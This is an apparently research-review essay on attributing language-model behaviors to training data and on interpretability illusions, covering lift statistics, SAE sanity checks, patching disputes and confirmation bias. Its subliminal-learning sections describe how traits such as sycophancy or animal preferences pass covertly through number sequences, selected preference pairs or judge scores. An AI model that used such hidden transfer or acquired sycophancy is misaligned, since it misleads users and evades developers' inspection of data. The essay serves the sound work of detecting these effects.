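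TURF examines only SFT data, although Tülu 3 was also trained with DPO and reinforcement learning. For three of the behaviors they traced, Murray and colleagues found that these later stages strengthened or weakened the behavior with no clear pattern, but did not eliminate it.

### Why a hit count needs a base rate

A count of 831 hits out of 1,000 sounds like strong evidence, and 212 hits sounds much weaker. But a count is informative only in comparison with the number of hits expected by chance, which depends on how common the attribute is in the whole dataset. The relevant quantity is a ratio, often called the lift:

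$$\text{lift}=\frac{P(\text{trigger}\mid\text{crux})}{P(\text{trigger})}=\frac{P(\text{crux}\mid\text{trigger})}{P(\text{crux})}$$

The two forms are equal by the definition of conditional probability. The first compares the share of formal questions among those whose answers contain code with their share among all questions. The second shows how much more often code appears after a formal question than after questions overall, which is what a developer wants to know. A lift of 1 means that formal questions and code are not associated.

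The 212 hits come from a case in which Tülu 3, when asked who created an AI model, claimed that Ai2 had made other companies' models. The training data contains only about 220 prompts that teach the model its identity, or 0.023% of the examples. A random sample of 1,000 examples would contain about 0.23 such prompts on average, so the lift is roughly 900. This estimate is rough because the cluster may include other questions about who makes AI models, but the 212 hits may well include most of the relevant prompts in the dataset.

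For formal wording, the base rate is missing. The next table shows what 831 hits would mean under three assumptions.

| Share of all training questions with formal wording | Hits expected by chance | Lift of 831 hits |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 16.6 |
| 40% | 400 | 2.1 |
| 80% | 800 | 1.04 |

The highest share seems unlikely for "highly formal and elaborate" wording. The figures for "elucidate" suggest a real association, since the coding dataset supplies far less than 85% of the training data. But one word that appears 2,000 times among 940,000 examples isn't enough to establish the lift for a whole style.

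The paper's appendix defines the trigger as the attribute with the highest raw count and does not adjust for how common each attribute is, which can change the result. In one of its examples, a user asks for an explanation of a sorting algorithm in ten words or fewer without code, and the model responds with code anyway. "Mentions a programming concept" received 847 hits, and "mentions Python" received 312. If programming concepts appeared in 25% of all training questions and Python in 8%, the lifts would be 3.4 and 3.9, so TURF would report the broader attribute even though Python had the stronger association.

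Ranking by lift alone would create the opposite problem, because rare attributes give unstable ratios. In the same example, "is in Korean" had 3 hits. If 0.1% of the questions were in Korean, the lift would be 3, but a random sample would contain three or more Korean questions about 8% of the time. The hits are also not fully independent, because each training answer has ten attributes and can supply more than one hit. Near-copies inflate the count further. A better rule would require a high lift and a minimum number of distinct examples.

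### Traits that leave no readable sign in the data

In all these cases, a person who read the right training examples could see the pattern. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that contain no readable sign of it. Alex Cloud and colleagues first described the effect in 2025, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes the usual setup. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue sequences of seemingly random numbers. They discard any response not in the required format, then fine-tune a "student", usually a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining numbers. When asked about its favorite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

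The effect can be large. In one experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the share of a student model's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

An analyst who traced this preference to the right examples would find a cluster of number sequences. The label "number sequences" would be accurate but would not explain the preference, because a developer has no reason to connect numbers with wolves. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, make this point about tracing methods in general, including TURF. They also cite earlier work showing that shuffling the numbers destroys the effect, even though the shuffled numbers look just as random to a reader. The cause is therefore a surface property in the sense used here, since it depends on the exact sequence of tokens and not on the text's meaning.

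Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the numbers might carry some faint meaning. For example, a teacher with a preference for cats could produce more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful associations, but the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. This suggests that the signal travels through accidental connections in the weights that teacher and student share. The evidence is tentative because they tried only one way of adding noise.

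They also looked for the trait in the original model's activations as it processed the numbers, but did not find it. An SAE works on activations, so its features would probably not separate these numbers from ordinary ones either.

#### Recovering the trait without reading the data

Hu and colleagues showed that the trait can sometimes still be named in words. Instead of adjusting the model's weights $\theta_0$ to fit the data, they search for the system prompt $s$ (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) that makes the training answers most likely:

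$$\min_s\;\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x,s)\right]$$

The SALVE method first fits a "soft prompt", a set of adjustable vectors that replaces the words of a prompt. It then has the same model express the soft prompt in ordinary sentences and keeps the sentences that best fit the data. On number sequences from teachers with four different favorite animals, 18 of 20 runs produced a prompt that named the right animal. Another language model, which proposed prompts after seeing examples from the data and the scores of its earlier proposals, named the animal in none of 20 runs. An automatic labeler that reads examples from a cluster is in much the same position as this second model.

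Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, recover the trait from changes in the weights instead. They train the same model separately on several datasets from one teacher and record the weight change $\Delta_j$ from each. The trait should appear to a similar degree in every change, while the skills vary from task to task. They therefore estimate the direction of the trait as

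$$\hat u\propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average change and $S$ measures how much the changes vary in each direction. Multiplying by the inverse of $S$ shrinks the directions that vary most. When they strongly amplified the resulting direction, the model mentioned the animal in response to unrelated prompts. The formula always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so someone still has to inspect the result.

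#### Preference data and judges' scores

The animal experiments are artificial, but Hu and colleagues also studied a version that uses real preference data. They scored 740,000 pairs by how much an instruction such as "You are extremely sycophantic" raised a model's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one, and kept the 25,000 pairs with the highest scores. According to the earlier work that introduced the method, the selected pairs appear unrelated to the instruction. DPO on them still made models more sycophantic, including models unrelated to the scoring model. Accurate topic labels for these pairs would not warn a developer about sycophancy.

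Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, report that a judge model can pass a trait to a student model through the scores it gives the student's own answers. The transfer disappeared when they removed only the difference in rewards between judges. In that case, searching only the texts would miss the scores, which carried the trait.

It is unclear how often this happens by accident. Nief and colleagues found that the transfer of animal preferences depended strongly on the settings of LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small number of added parameters, and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also largely disappeared when the test used a different system prompt from training. They saw no transfer with Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe saw nearly complete transfer with the same model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also describes the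 phenomenon as brittle, but reports consistent clusters of related traits that transfer together. Hu and colleagues attribute many failed transfers to how the student learns, because SALVE could recover the animal even from data that had not changed the student's preference. Subliminal learning is therefore an unlikely first explanation for an ordinary failure, but it shows that a search for suspicious content can miss the cause.

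### Values that follow refusals

A label that seems to describe something abstract, such as a value, can also follow the form of an answer. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* examined how post-training changes the values that a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model expresses. The test has 43,960 questions, each involving a choice between two of 265 values. A language model grades each answer by comparing it with examples that range from strongly opposing a value to strongly favoring it.

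For some values, the examples most strongly in favor were consistently refusals. For example, refusing a request counted as support for "intellectual property rights". A model that learns to refuse more often will therefore seem to have acquired several values at once. Among 12 leading models, many value rankings correlated strongly with how often the examples for each value were refusals. The correlation was positive for Claude models and negative for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

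The researchers then built a second test with questions and examples chosen to avoid refusals. The changes in values still correlated with the refusal rates from the first test, but less strongly. So part of the original pattern was probably an artifact of the first test, and part may reflect a real tendency of safety-related values to rise and fall together.

They also tried to predict the changes from the training data alone. For each value, they measured how closely the training examples aligned with a direction for that value and averaged the result over the dataset. They did this once with the model's activations and once with text embeddings, which contain no information about the model. The embeddings worked surprisingly well and predicted the effects of SFT better than the activations did, although the activations were better for DPO.

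This success is consistent with the problems described above. In broad datasets, the texts state the values openly, and the values are spread so widely that 1% of the data gave similar predictions. The embeddings failed on a dataset of faulty computer code, which changed some of the model's safety-related values even though the prompts looked like ordinary programming questions. The activations still gave a moderately accurate prediction for that dataset.

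Refusals also make correct predictions harder to interpret. A few main directions, one of which separated safety-related values from the others, sometimes predicted the changes slightly better than the full set did. A prediction about intellectual property may therefore be correct because refusals were predicted correctly. To test whether a dataset teaches respect for intellectual property in particular, a developer would have to change how the dataset's answers treat that subject while keeping the number of refusals the same.

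A property can be on the surface or part of the content, and in either case it may or may not cause the behavior.

| | Causes the behavior | Does not cause the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Surface property | The phrase "I hope it is correct". Models trained on answers without it never used it. | Bold formatting, in an experiment where removing it from the training data had no effect. |
| Content | Answers that accept or deny an invention. Adding true inventions with accepting answers reduced false denials. | Readable references to an animal. A student can acquire the teacher's preference from data that contain none. |

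## Interpretability illusions and the tests that expose them

In the invented dataset of twelve examples, "flattering the user" was a wrong label for a cluster that also contained a birthday card and a team chant. Anyone who read the cluster's texts would notice the mistake. Reading the texts doesn't expose an interpretability illusion, because every text shown fits the explanation even though it is false.

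The difference lies in how well the evidence separates a true explanation from a false one. Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio,

$$\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{explanation true})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{explanation false})}$$

A ratio of 10 is good support, while a ratio near 1 means that the evidence would look much the same either way. In an illusion, the ratio is close to 1, but readers think it is large.

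### One neuron with three meanings

The term "interpretability illusion" comes from a study of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and each position in the list is called a neuron. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried to find out what single neurons mean by reading the ten sentences that gave each neuron its highest values. The meaning they found for neuron 221 depended on where the sentences came from.

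| Dataset | Sentences | Published top sentences for neuron 221 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | Ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages for question answering | 58,645 | Report an event and begin with its date |
| Novels | 198,085 | Someone takes an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

A researcher with only the Quora questions would have had good reason to write "song titles" and stop there.

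To see how common this was, the researchers judged sets of ten sentences, with two people judging each set. They knew the dataset but not whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Some of the top sentences belonged to neurons and others to random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all 768 neurons.

| Set of ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
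|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

From these numbers, the likelihood ratio is 80/14, or about 5.7, for the claim that a neuron sorts sentences by something rather than nothing. It is 80/82, or about 1, for the claim that the neuron is a special unit of meaning rather than an arbitrary direction. The same ten sentences therefore support the first claim but provide essentially no evidence for or against the second. Across the datasets, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

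### Three sources of the illusion

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to the datasets, the geometry of the embeddings and the annotators.

Each dataset covers only a narrow part of the language, and a simple linear classifier could use BERT's embeddings to tell the datasets apart with high accuracy. In an invented two-dimensional example, questions about songs lie at (3, 4), sentences about dated events lie at (3, −4), and all other sentences have a first coordinate below 3. A neuron whose activation equals the first coordinate is most active on both groups. If the song questions appear only in Quora and the event sentences only in Wikipedia, the neuron's top sentences show a single pattern in each dataset, although the two groups are 8 units apart and share only that coordinate.

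The geometry of the embedding space explains why there is a pattern at all. If the top ten sentences come from one neighborhood, they will resemble one another whatever the neuron does. The researchers compared how similar top sentences are to one another with how similar a top sentence is to its nearest neighbors. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two distributions overlapped by 0.026 for sets with a pattern and by 0.010 for sets without one. The difference is statistically significant, which suggests that neighborhoods contribute to the patterns. But both overlaps are small, so the result is weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion that neighborhoods are the main source.

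Unusual sentences add to the problem. The 1% of Quora questions farthest from the rest took up 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons. However, removing the most distant 10% did not eliminate the illusion.

The annotators are the third source. One recorded 0.56 patterns per direction and another recorded 1.6, so the findings depended partly on the annotator.

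### Concepts that hold in only one dataset

Some directions have a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues call a concept global if it becomes more common along a direction anywhere in the embedding space. They call it dataset-level if this holds only in the region that one dataset occupies, and local if it forms a cluster but has no direction.

To estimate how many directions are global, they sorted the sentences of each dataset into five equal groups by a neuron's value and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. In any one dataset, 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% for a random order. Only 1.9% showed it in all four datasets (the three above and a larger sample of Wikipedia). Chance would produce far fewer trends shared by all four, so global directions exist, but only 6 to 8% of the trends in a single dataset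 also appeared in the other three.

Researchers developed SAEs partly because single neurons, like those in BERT, tend to mix several meanings. The same problem can still arise with SAE features when an explainer labels a feature on web text and an analyst then uses the label for post-training data. For example, a feature might be active on half of all legal disclaimers, half of all assistant refusals, and nothing else.

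| | Disclaimers in the data | Refusals in the data | What the feature's active texts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 1% | 0.01% | 99% disclaimers |
| Post-training data | 0.01% | 2% | 99.5% refusals |

An explainer that reads web text will produce the label "legal disclaimers", which will score very well on new web text but is wrong for nearly every example in post-training data. A more capable explainer would not help, because this one read its texts correctly. A developer who trusts the label may look for legal documents when the post-training data contain too many refusals.

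Kowal and colleagues' label about slavery and race relations could be wrong in this way. The risk is lower for features that respond to only one thing, but a label score from a single dataset isn't enough to identify them.

### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

A more drastic check is to remove everything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on several altered versions of them. (A transformer is the type of network behind nearly all language models.)

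- In one version, they kept the weights from before the first training step.
- In two others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. One of these kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token at the input, and the other replaced them too.
- As a control, they kept the trained weights but gave the model fresh noise in place of every token's vector, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

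A language model then labeled 100 features from each SAE and tried to use the labels to identify the tokens that activated each feature. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower, which agrees with earlier work on a one-layer model where label scores separated trained from random.

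The probable reason is that a random network still treats the same word in the same way. If an activation is a sum of a few directions, $a=\sum_i s_i d_i$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wa=\sum_i s_i\,(Wd_i)$$

The directions have changed, but the same few parts are active with the same strengths, so an SAE can find them again. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, and toy experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that these may make the activations sparser. The researchers do not establish which effect matters more.

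The published examples fit this account. In one untrained network, a feature was active on the word "papers", and its label described written documents such as academic papers and court records. That label is accurate enough, but it describes a word in the input. Another feature, from a network with random weights, was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting company. The explainer labeled it as people or entities with authority over something.

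Heap and colleagues then measured how widely each feature spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

A feature active only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In random models, it was generally lower and did not rise this way. Features in those models that covered more tokens also usually had labels that scored worse. Only trained models had features that covered many tokens and had labels that scored well.

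The experiment shows that a high average label score isn't enough to conclude that the model has learned the labeled concepts. It doesn't show that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones, and Heap and colleagues explicitly say they don't claim this. A feature with a high score on many different words is still good evidence that the model learned something, because the random networks produced no features like it.

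In concept-level attribution, the features of an untrained network could sort training data into groups by the words it contains, and many of those groups would get accurate labels even though the network has no matching concepts.

### Random parts inside the SAE

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomizes the SAE and leaves the language model intact. The near-equal label scores mentioned earlier, 0.87 and 0.90, come from comparing fully trained SAEs with SAEs whose feature directions had to stay close to their random starting points. The two kinds also scored nearly the same, 0.73 and 0.72, on a task that requires changing one fact about a city while preserving others.

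Although their directions had to stay close to the starting point, these SAEs could still learn a good deal. Each direction could turn until its cosine with the starting point fell to 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees, while unrelated directions in a model of this size have a cosine near 0. In a stricter version, the researchers fixed the weights that determine when each feature is active at random values, and only about 30% of those features had a label score above 0.7. Training therefore improves the features by more than the headline comparison suggests.

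The researchers also searched for a named concept, such as positive sentiment, by picking the single feature that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. Fully trained SAEs reached about 0.70 accuracy and the stricter random version reached 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance, just as some of 25,000 unrelated clusters will seem to match a behavior.

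The paper also tests SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs accounted for 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. If real data behave similarly, an SAE may have no feature for a rare kind of training example, and a search for the cause of a behavior will return a more common feature that overlaps with that kind of example. The paper presents its results as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

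### The dead salmon argument

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found voxels that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of voxels tested. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025), a "dead salmon" is any case in which a full analysis returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. These cases are one kind of interpretability illusion.

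Méloux and colleagues observe that SAEs, probes, maps of the input features that matter most to a prediction, and searches for circuits (the parts of a network that carry out a task) all produce explanations even for random networks. They answer the objection that better methods will fix each flaw by arguing that the fixes so far, such as limiting a probe's complexity, are mostly statistical remedies introduced case by case. A harder objection is that a random network, unlike a dead salmon in a brain scanner, still carries information about the words it has read, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. An SAE that finds words in such a network has therefore found something real, and the only mistake is to present the finding as something the network learned.

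The next premise is that researchers should compare a result with the same analysis of random networks and not with guessing. If $n$ of $B$ random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+n}{B+1}$$

Méloux and colleagues applied this test to probes on BERT, using 100 random networks. Probes for whether a film review was positive did better than chance at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. For parts of speech, it could distinguish them only at the middle layers. In a third experiment, probes predicted the locations of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. Probes on the input embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38%. Probes on the trained layers did slightly better than those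 on the random layers at first, and clearly better by the final layers.

A failed test is easy to misread. A layer that does no better than a random one at predicting parts of speech may still contain that information, because the words themselves reveal it. Méloux and colleagues also make this point, and add that different random baselines are suited to different questions. Their claim that full randomization leaves no "dead salmons", or spurious findings, is too strong, since a test at the 5% level can still pass one random network in twenty.

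The deepest premise is that even perfect measurements often fit several incompatible explanations. The paper's example is a network with an input $X$ of 0 or 1, two internal units $A$ and $B$ that both copy $X$, and the output

$$Y=A\lor B$$

which is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting $B$ to 0 leaves the output correct, so "the network works through $A$" fits. Setting $A$ to 0 instead supports "the network works through $B$". Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple. Training data can have the same structure, as with the interchangeable examples 4 and 5 of the invented dataset.

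The researcher could tell these explanations apart by testing more interventions. If $X$ is 0, setting $A$ to 1 makes the output 1, which the explanation through $B$ alone can't account for. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out the explanation through $A$ alone, leaving only the explanation with both units. Méloux and colleagues include this solution in their example, but they argue that in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. The premise is therefore a claim about current practice more than about what researchers could ever know.

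Méloux and colleagues conclude that an explanation is a statistical estimate. They recommend that researchers state which questions it has to answer and which kinds of explanation they considered, and report every explanation that fits, with its uncertainty. They exempt exploratory work from these rules. Even if an explanation only has to be useful, as a pragmatist might argue, measuring its usefulness requires a baseline, because a random cluster might have been just as useful. A more serious limitation, which they concede, is that an analyst can still choose the questions so that a favored explanation wins, and the rules only make that choice visible.

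### A disputed case: patching a direction

In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on one input and replaces some of its activations with those from another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along a single direction can mislead, although interventions seem safer than reading top examples because they let the researcher see the effect of a change.

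Their simplest network turns an input $x$ into three units $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always 0, so the output normally comes from the third unit alone and equals $x$. When $x=1$, patching from an input of 5 along the direction that combines the first two units equally changes the units to $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output to 5, as if the network stored its input along that direction. The first unit differs between the two inputs, so the patch shifts both of the first two units, and the output changes because the second is no longer 0.

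They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, in a task where the model must name the person who receives something. Patching one direction in a middle layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, the reduction was 13.5%, and patching the whole layer did not reduce the preference. A direction elsewhere in the model passed the same checks.

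Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that good explanations also fail the removal check. In the three-unit network, applying the check to the third unit, which everyone agrees is the right one, leaves only 20% of the effect. They add that the GPT-2 patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They view the supposed illusions as facts about the geometry of activations.

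Wu and colleagues are right that the removal check can't settle the matter alone. But the result for the whole layer doesn't depend on that check, and it still counts against the GPT-2 direction. Makelov and colleagues also note that several components may share a task, so one can matter without changing many answers. For concept-level attribution, the dispute is a reason for caution about steering. If strengthening a "flattery" feature makes a model flatter users, the feature can produce the behavior, but the model may normally produce it in another way. The experiment also doesn't show which training data led to the behavior.

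### Four tests and what they miss

These cases suggest four tests that an analyst can run before paying for any retraining. None of them covers all three errors.

| Test | Choice made after seeing the behavior | Wrong label | Surface property mistaken for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second dataset | Detects a chance link if the analyst also measures the behavior again | Detects labels that hold in only one dataset | Misses it if both datasets pair the property with the same content |
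| Random directions | Detects it if the analyst repeats the whole search | Misses it | Misses it |
| Untrained network | Misses it | Misses it | Shows that wording alone can form the group, but not whether wording is the cause |
| Rival explanation | Misses it if both explanations come from the same search | Detects it if the rival is a better label | Detects it if the rival names the right property |

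The most useful second dataset is usually the post-training data itself. If the examples on which the feature is active there don't fit the label, the label may be wrong, or the feature may have no clear meaning. The documentation for *Interpreto* (2025), a software library for explaining language models, lists this among the field's unsolved problems. According to the documentation, the fault can lie with the model, the set of concepts or the interpretation, and researchers lack a way to tell which.

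A test with random directions has to repeat the whole search, as a permutation test does, so that the best of 25,000 features is compared with the best of 25,000 random directions, using groups of the same size. The BERT study found that random directions also sort texts by meaning, so a feature that fails to beat them may still be related to the behavior, but the test gives no reason to single it out as the explanation. A feature that only tracks the source of the texts could still pass.

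An untrained network has no behavior to explain, so the analyst can use it only to group the data, and the influence scores should still come from the trained model. If groups based on the untrained network's features account for the behavior equally well, the original features add little beyond shared words. But shared words sometimes cause the behavior, as with Tülu 3's "I hope it is correct". For a question about post-training, the model from just before SFT or DPO is often a better baseline, because it shows which features the model already had.

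Testing a rival explanation requires examples for which the two explanations predict different influence scores. Suppose that most examples in a cluster labeled "flattery" come from one supplier. The analyst can compare the scores of that supplier's blunt answers with those of flattering answers from other suppliers. If the scores are accurate, high scores for the blunt answers and low scores for the flattering ones would favor the supplier's style over flattery as the explanation.

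## Confirmation bias in reading features and clusters

In several of these tests, someone has to decide whether a text fits an explanation, and a person who already believes the explanation may decide differently from one who doesn't. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, which Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, defines as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favor a belief, expectation or hypothesis one already has. People usually do this without realizing it, and they do it even when they have nothing at stake in the answer.

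The classic experiment on confirmation bias comes from Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule. To discover it, the students wrote other sets of three numbers and learned after each one whether it followed the rule. They were supposed to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order", but 22 students first announced a wrong one, such as "increasing by two". Six were right the first time, and one never announced a rule.

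The 22 students who were wrong had tried 3.7 sets on average, while those who were right had tried 8. Fifteen of the 22 had tried only sets that fitted the ideas they had written down. Someone who believes the rule is "increasing by two" and tries 6, 8, 10 and then 3, 5, 7 will hear "yes" both times. Trying 1, 2, 10 would expose the mistake.

People can also interpret the same evidence differently. Nickerson describes a study in which two groups watched the same video of a child taking a test. Those who believed the child came from a wealthy background rated her abilities above her grade level, and those who believed she came from a poor background rated them below it.

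### Bias without selection, and selection without bias

Post hoc selection and confirmation bias can each occur without the other. Post hoc selection concerns when and how people choose a cluster, while confirmation bias concerns how they gather or interpret the evidence for it.

| | Cluster named before seeing the behavior | Cluster chosen after seeing the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Even-handed reading | Someone who doesn't know the hypothesis checks the examples in one cluster | A program scores 25,000 clusters and reports the highest |
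| Reading in favor of the hypothesis | A developer tests one cluster and counts doubtful examples as support | A developer browses clusters until one seems right, then looks for examples that fit |

The two errors need different remedies. Fresh data would expose the program's chance result, but a developer who counts doubtful examples as support will do the same with fresh examples. A stricter significance threshold doesn't correct the developer's bias either, because the miscounting happens before anyone calculates a p-value.

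### Where the bias enters a study

Suppose a developer suspects that praise in the training data taught a chatbot to flatter users. This suspicion can affect the study before anyone reads an example. If the developer traces only the most flattering answers, the results can't show whether the same training data influence blunt answers just as much. Kowal and colleagues used the highest-rated answers as test texts, which makes sense for finding data that strengthen a trait but leaves the same question open.

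The developer then decides which training examples to read and how to describe them. Kowal and colleagues say one advantage of Concept Influence is that the data it finds look more like the target concept, such as "evil". But a reader who expects evil examples may see evil in ambiguous ones. The paper's main evidence avoids this problem. Half of each dataset was misaligned by design, so the researchers could count how many misaligned examples each method ranked highly, and they also retrained models on filtered data.

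When a reader stops affects how well a label seems to fit, even if they judge each example fairly. Suppose a label has nothing to do with a cluster and has a 50% chance of fitting each example. A reader who goes through exactly 20 examples has a 25% chance of ending with at least three more that fit than don't, but the chance of reaching that lead within 20 examples rises to 50% if the reader stops as soon as it occurs.

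A vague label leaves more room for interpretation. If 8 of 20 examples clearly fit "exaggerated tone", 8 clearly don't and 4 are debatable, the label fits from 40% to 60% of them, depending on how many of the debatable examples the reader counts. Nickerson mentions a related study in which people readily accepted a personality sketch as a description of themselves and seldom considered how well it would describe others.

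Finally, the developer may try the explanation on several kinds of prompts and report only those on which it worked. Someone convinced of the explanation can easily dismiss the failures as bad prompts. Confirmation bias then leads to post hoc selection, because the developer chooses which cases to report based on their results.

### Ten examples and a label that is too broad

In this invented case, a feature has the label "praise for the user", but it actually responds only to praise for creative writing.

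| No. | Text | Feature active | Fits the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calls the user's poem moving | yes | yes |
| 2 | Admires the plot of the user's short story | yes | yes |
| 3 | Compliments the rhymes in the user's song | yes | yes |
| 4 | Calls the user's film script gripping | yes | yes |
| 5 | Praises the opening of the user's novel | yes | yes |
| 6 | Calls the user's business plan brilliant | no | yes |
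| 7 | Admires the user's spreadsheet | no | yes |
| 8 | Compliments the user's marathon time | no | yes |
| 9 | Corrects a date in the user's essay | no | no |
| 10 | Explains how tides work | no | no |

Examples 1 to 5 all fit the label, and so would the next hundred active texts. Active texts will contain praise whether the feature responds to praise in general or only to praise for creative writing, so finding praise in them has a likelihood ratio of 1. Only examples 6 to 8 show that the label is too broad. A developer who had read only the first five would wrongly expect the feature's group of training examples to include flattery about business plans.

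Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, worked out which observations can expose which errors. Their analysis applies to a feature and its label as follows.

| Texts the reader examines | Error they can expose |
|---|---|
| Texts on which the feature is active | The label is too narrow, because some of them don't fit it |
| Texts on which the feature is inactive | The label is too broad, because some of them fit it |
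| Texts that fit the label | The label is too broad, because the feature is inactive on some of them |
| Texts that don't fit the label | The label is too narrow, because the feature is active on some of them |

Wason's students mostly tried sets of numbers that fitted their own rules, so they could have discovered only that a rule was too broad, when in fact their rules were too narrow. By contrast, someone who reads only the texts that activate a feature can't tell when its label is too broad, because they never see texts that fit the label but don't activate the feature.

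Klayman and Ha argue that looking at positive cases is often sensible and shouldn't count as a bias in itself. If a property is rare and the hypothesis covers about the right number of cases, a positive case is more likely to reveal an error than a negative one. Reading the texts on which a feature is active is therefore a reasonable start.

The next step should be to look for texts that fit the label. In the earlier example, the feature is active on one text in 1,000 and the label fits one in 100. A random inactive text reveals the error 0.9% of the time, compared with 90% for a text chosen because it fits the label.

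### Three experts and the order of reading

Kim and colleagues observed how their three experts worked. Two read a feature's texts and formed a hypothesis before looking at the descriptions the labeling models agreed on. The third read these descriptions first and later reversed three judgments. In one case, this expert read the description "missing", found few matches in the texts and marked the labels as needing revision. On closer inspection, the expert noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted the labels.

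Kim and colleagues call this anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first information one receives. But the expert first rejected the labels and only later accepted them, so the expert didn't believe a label too readily. The word "missing" may have led the expert to search too literally. Alternatively, the first judgment may have been right, and the expert may have later stretched "missing" to cover an omitted citation.

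The same expert was the only one to use the automatic scores to check judgments. The expert took good scores as confirmation, but reread the texts when scores were bad and kept the original judgment every time. This pattern could reflect either confirmation bias or correct original judgments.

Three experts are too few to show that reading order matters. If order had no effect and exactly one expert was going to reverse judgments in this way, the expert who read the descriptions first had a one in three chance of being that one. The experts also chose their own order, so the difference may have come from their experience or habits.

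The third expert labeled 36 features at that stage, so three reversals are about 8%. If the rate were 2% for people who read the examples first, a proper test would need roughly 200 judgments in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if only a few readers made the judgments, because judgments by the same person are not independent.

### What people learn from examples

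Larger experiments have tested how well people understand units in image networks, which respond to certain images much as a feature responds to certain texts. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then asked them to guess which of two new photographs would activate it more. Participants were right 92% of the time after seeing natural photographs and 82% after seeing synthetic images designed to activate the unit as strongly as possible.

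Participants tended to do worse when they saw only images with strong activations, which supports also showing readers texts that don't activate the feature. Experts did no better than lay people, but that comparison had 23 participants, which may be too few to detect a small difference.

These scores come from an easy version of the task, in which the new photographs were among those that activated the unit most or least. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine networks. Accuracy was about 80% with natural examples and test images from the extremes of activation, but they report that it fell sharply as the task became harder. Someone who checks a label only against the strongest examples is likely to overestimate how well it describes the rest.

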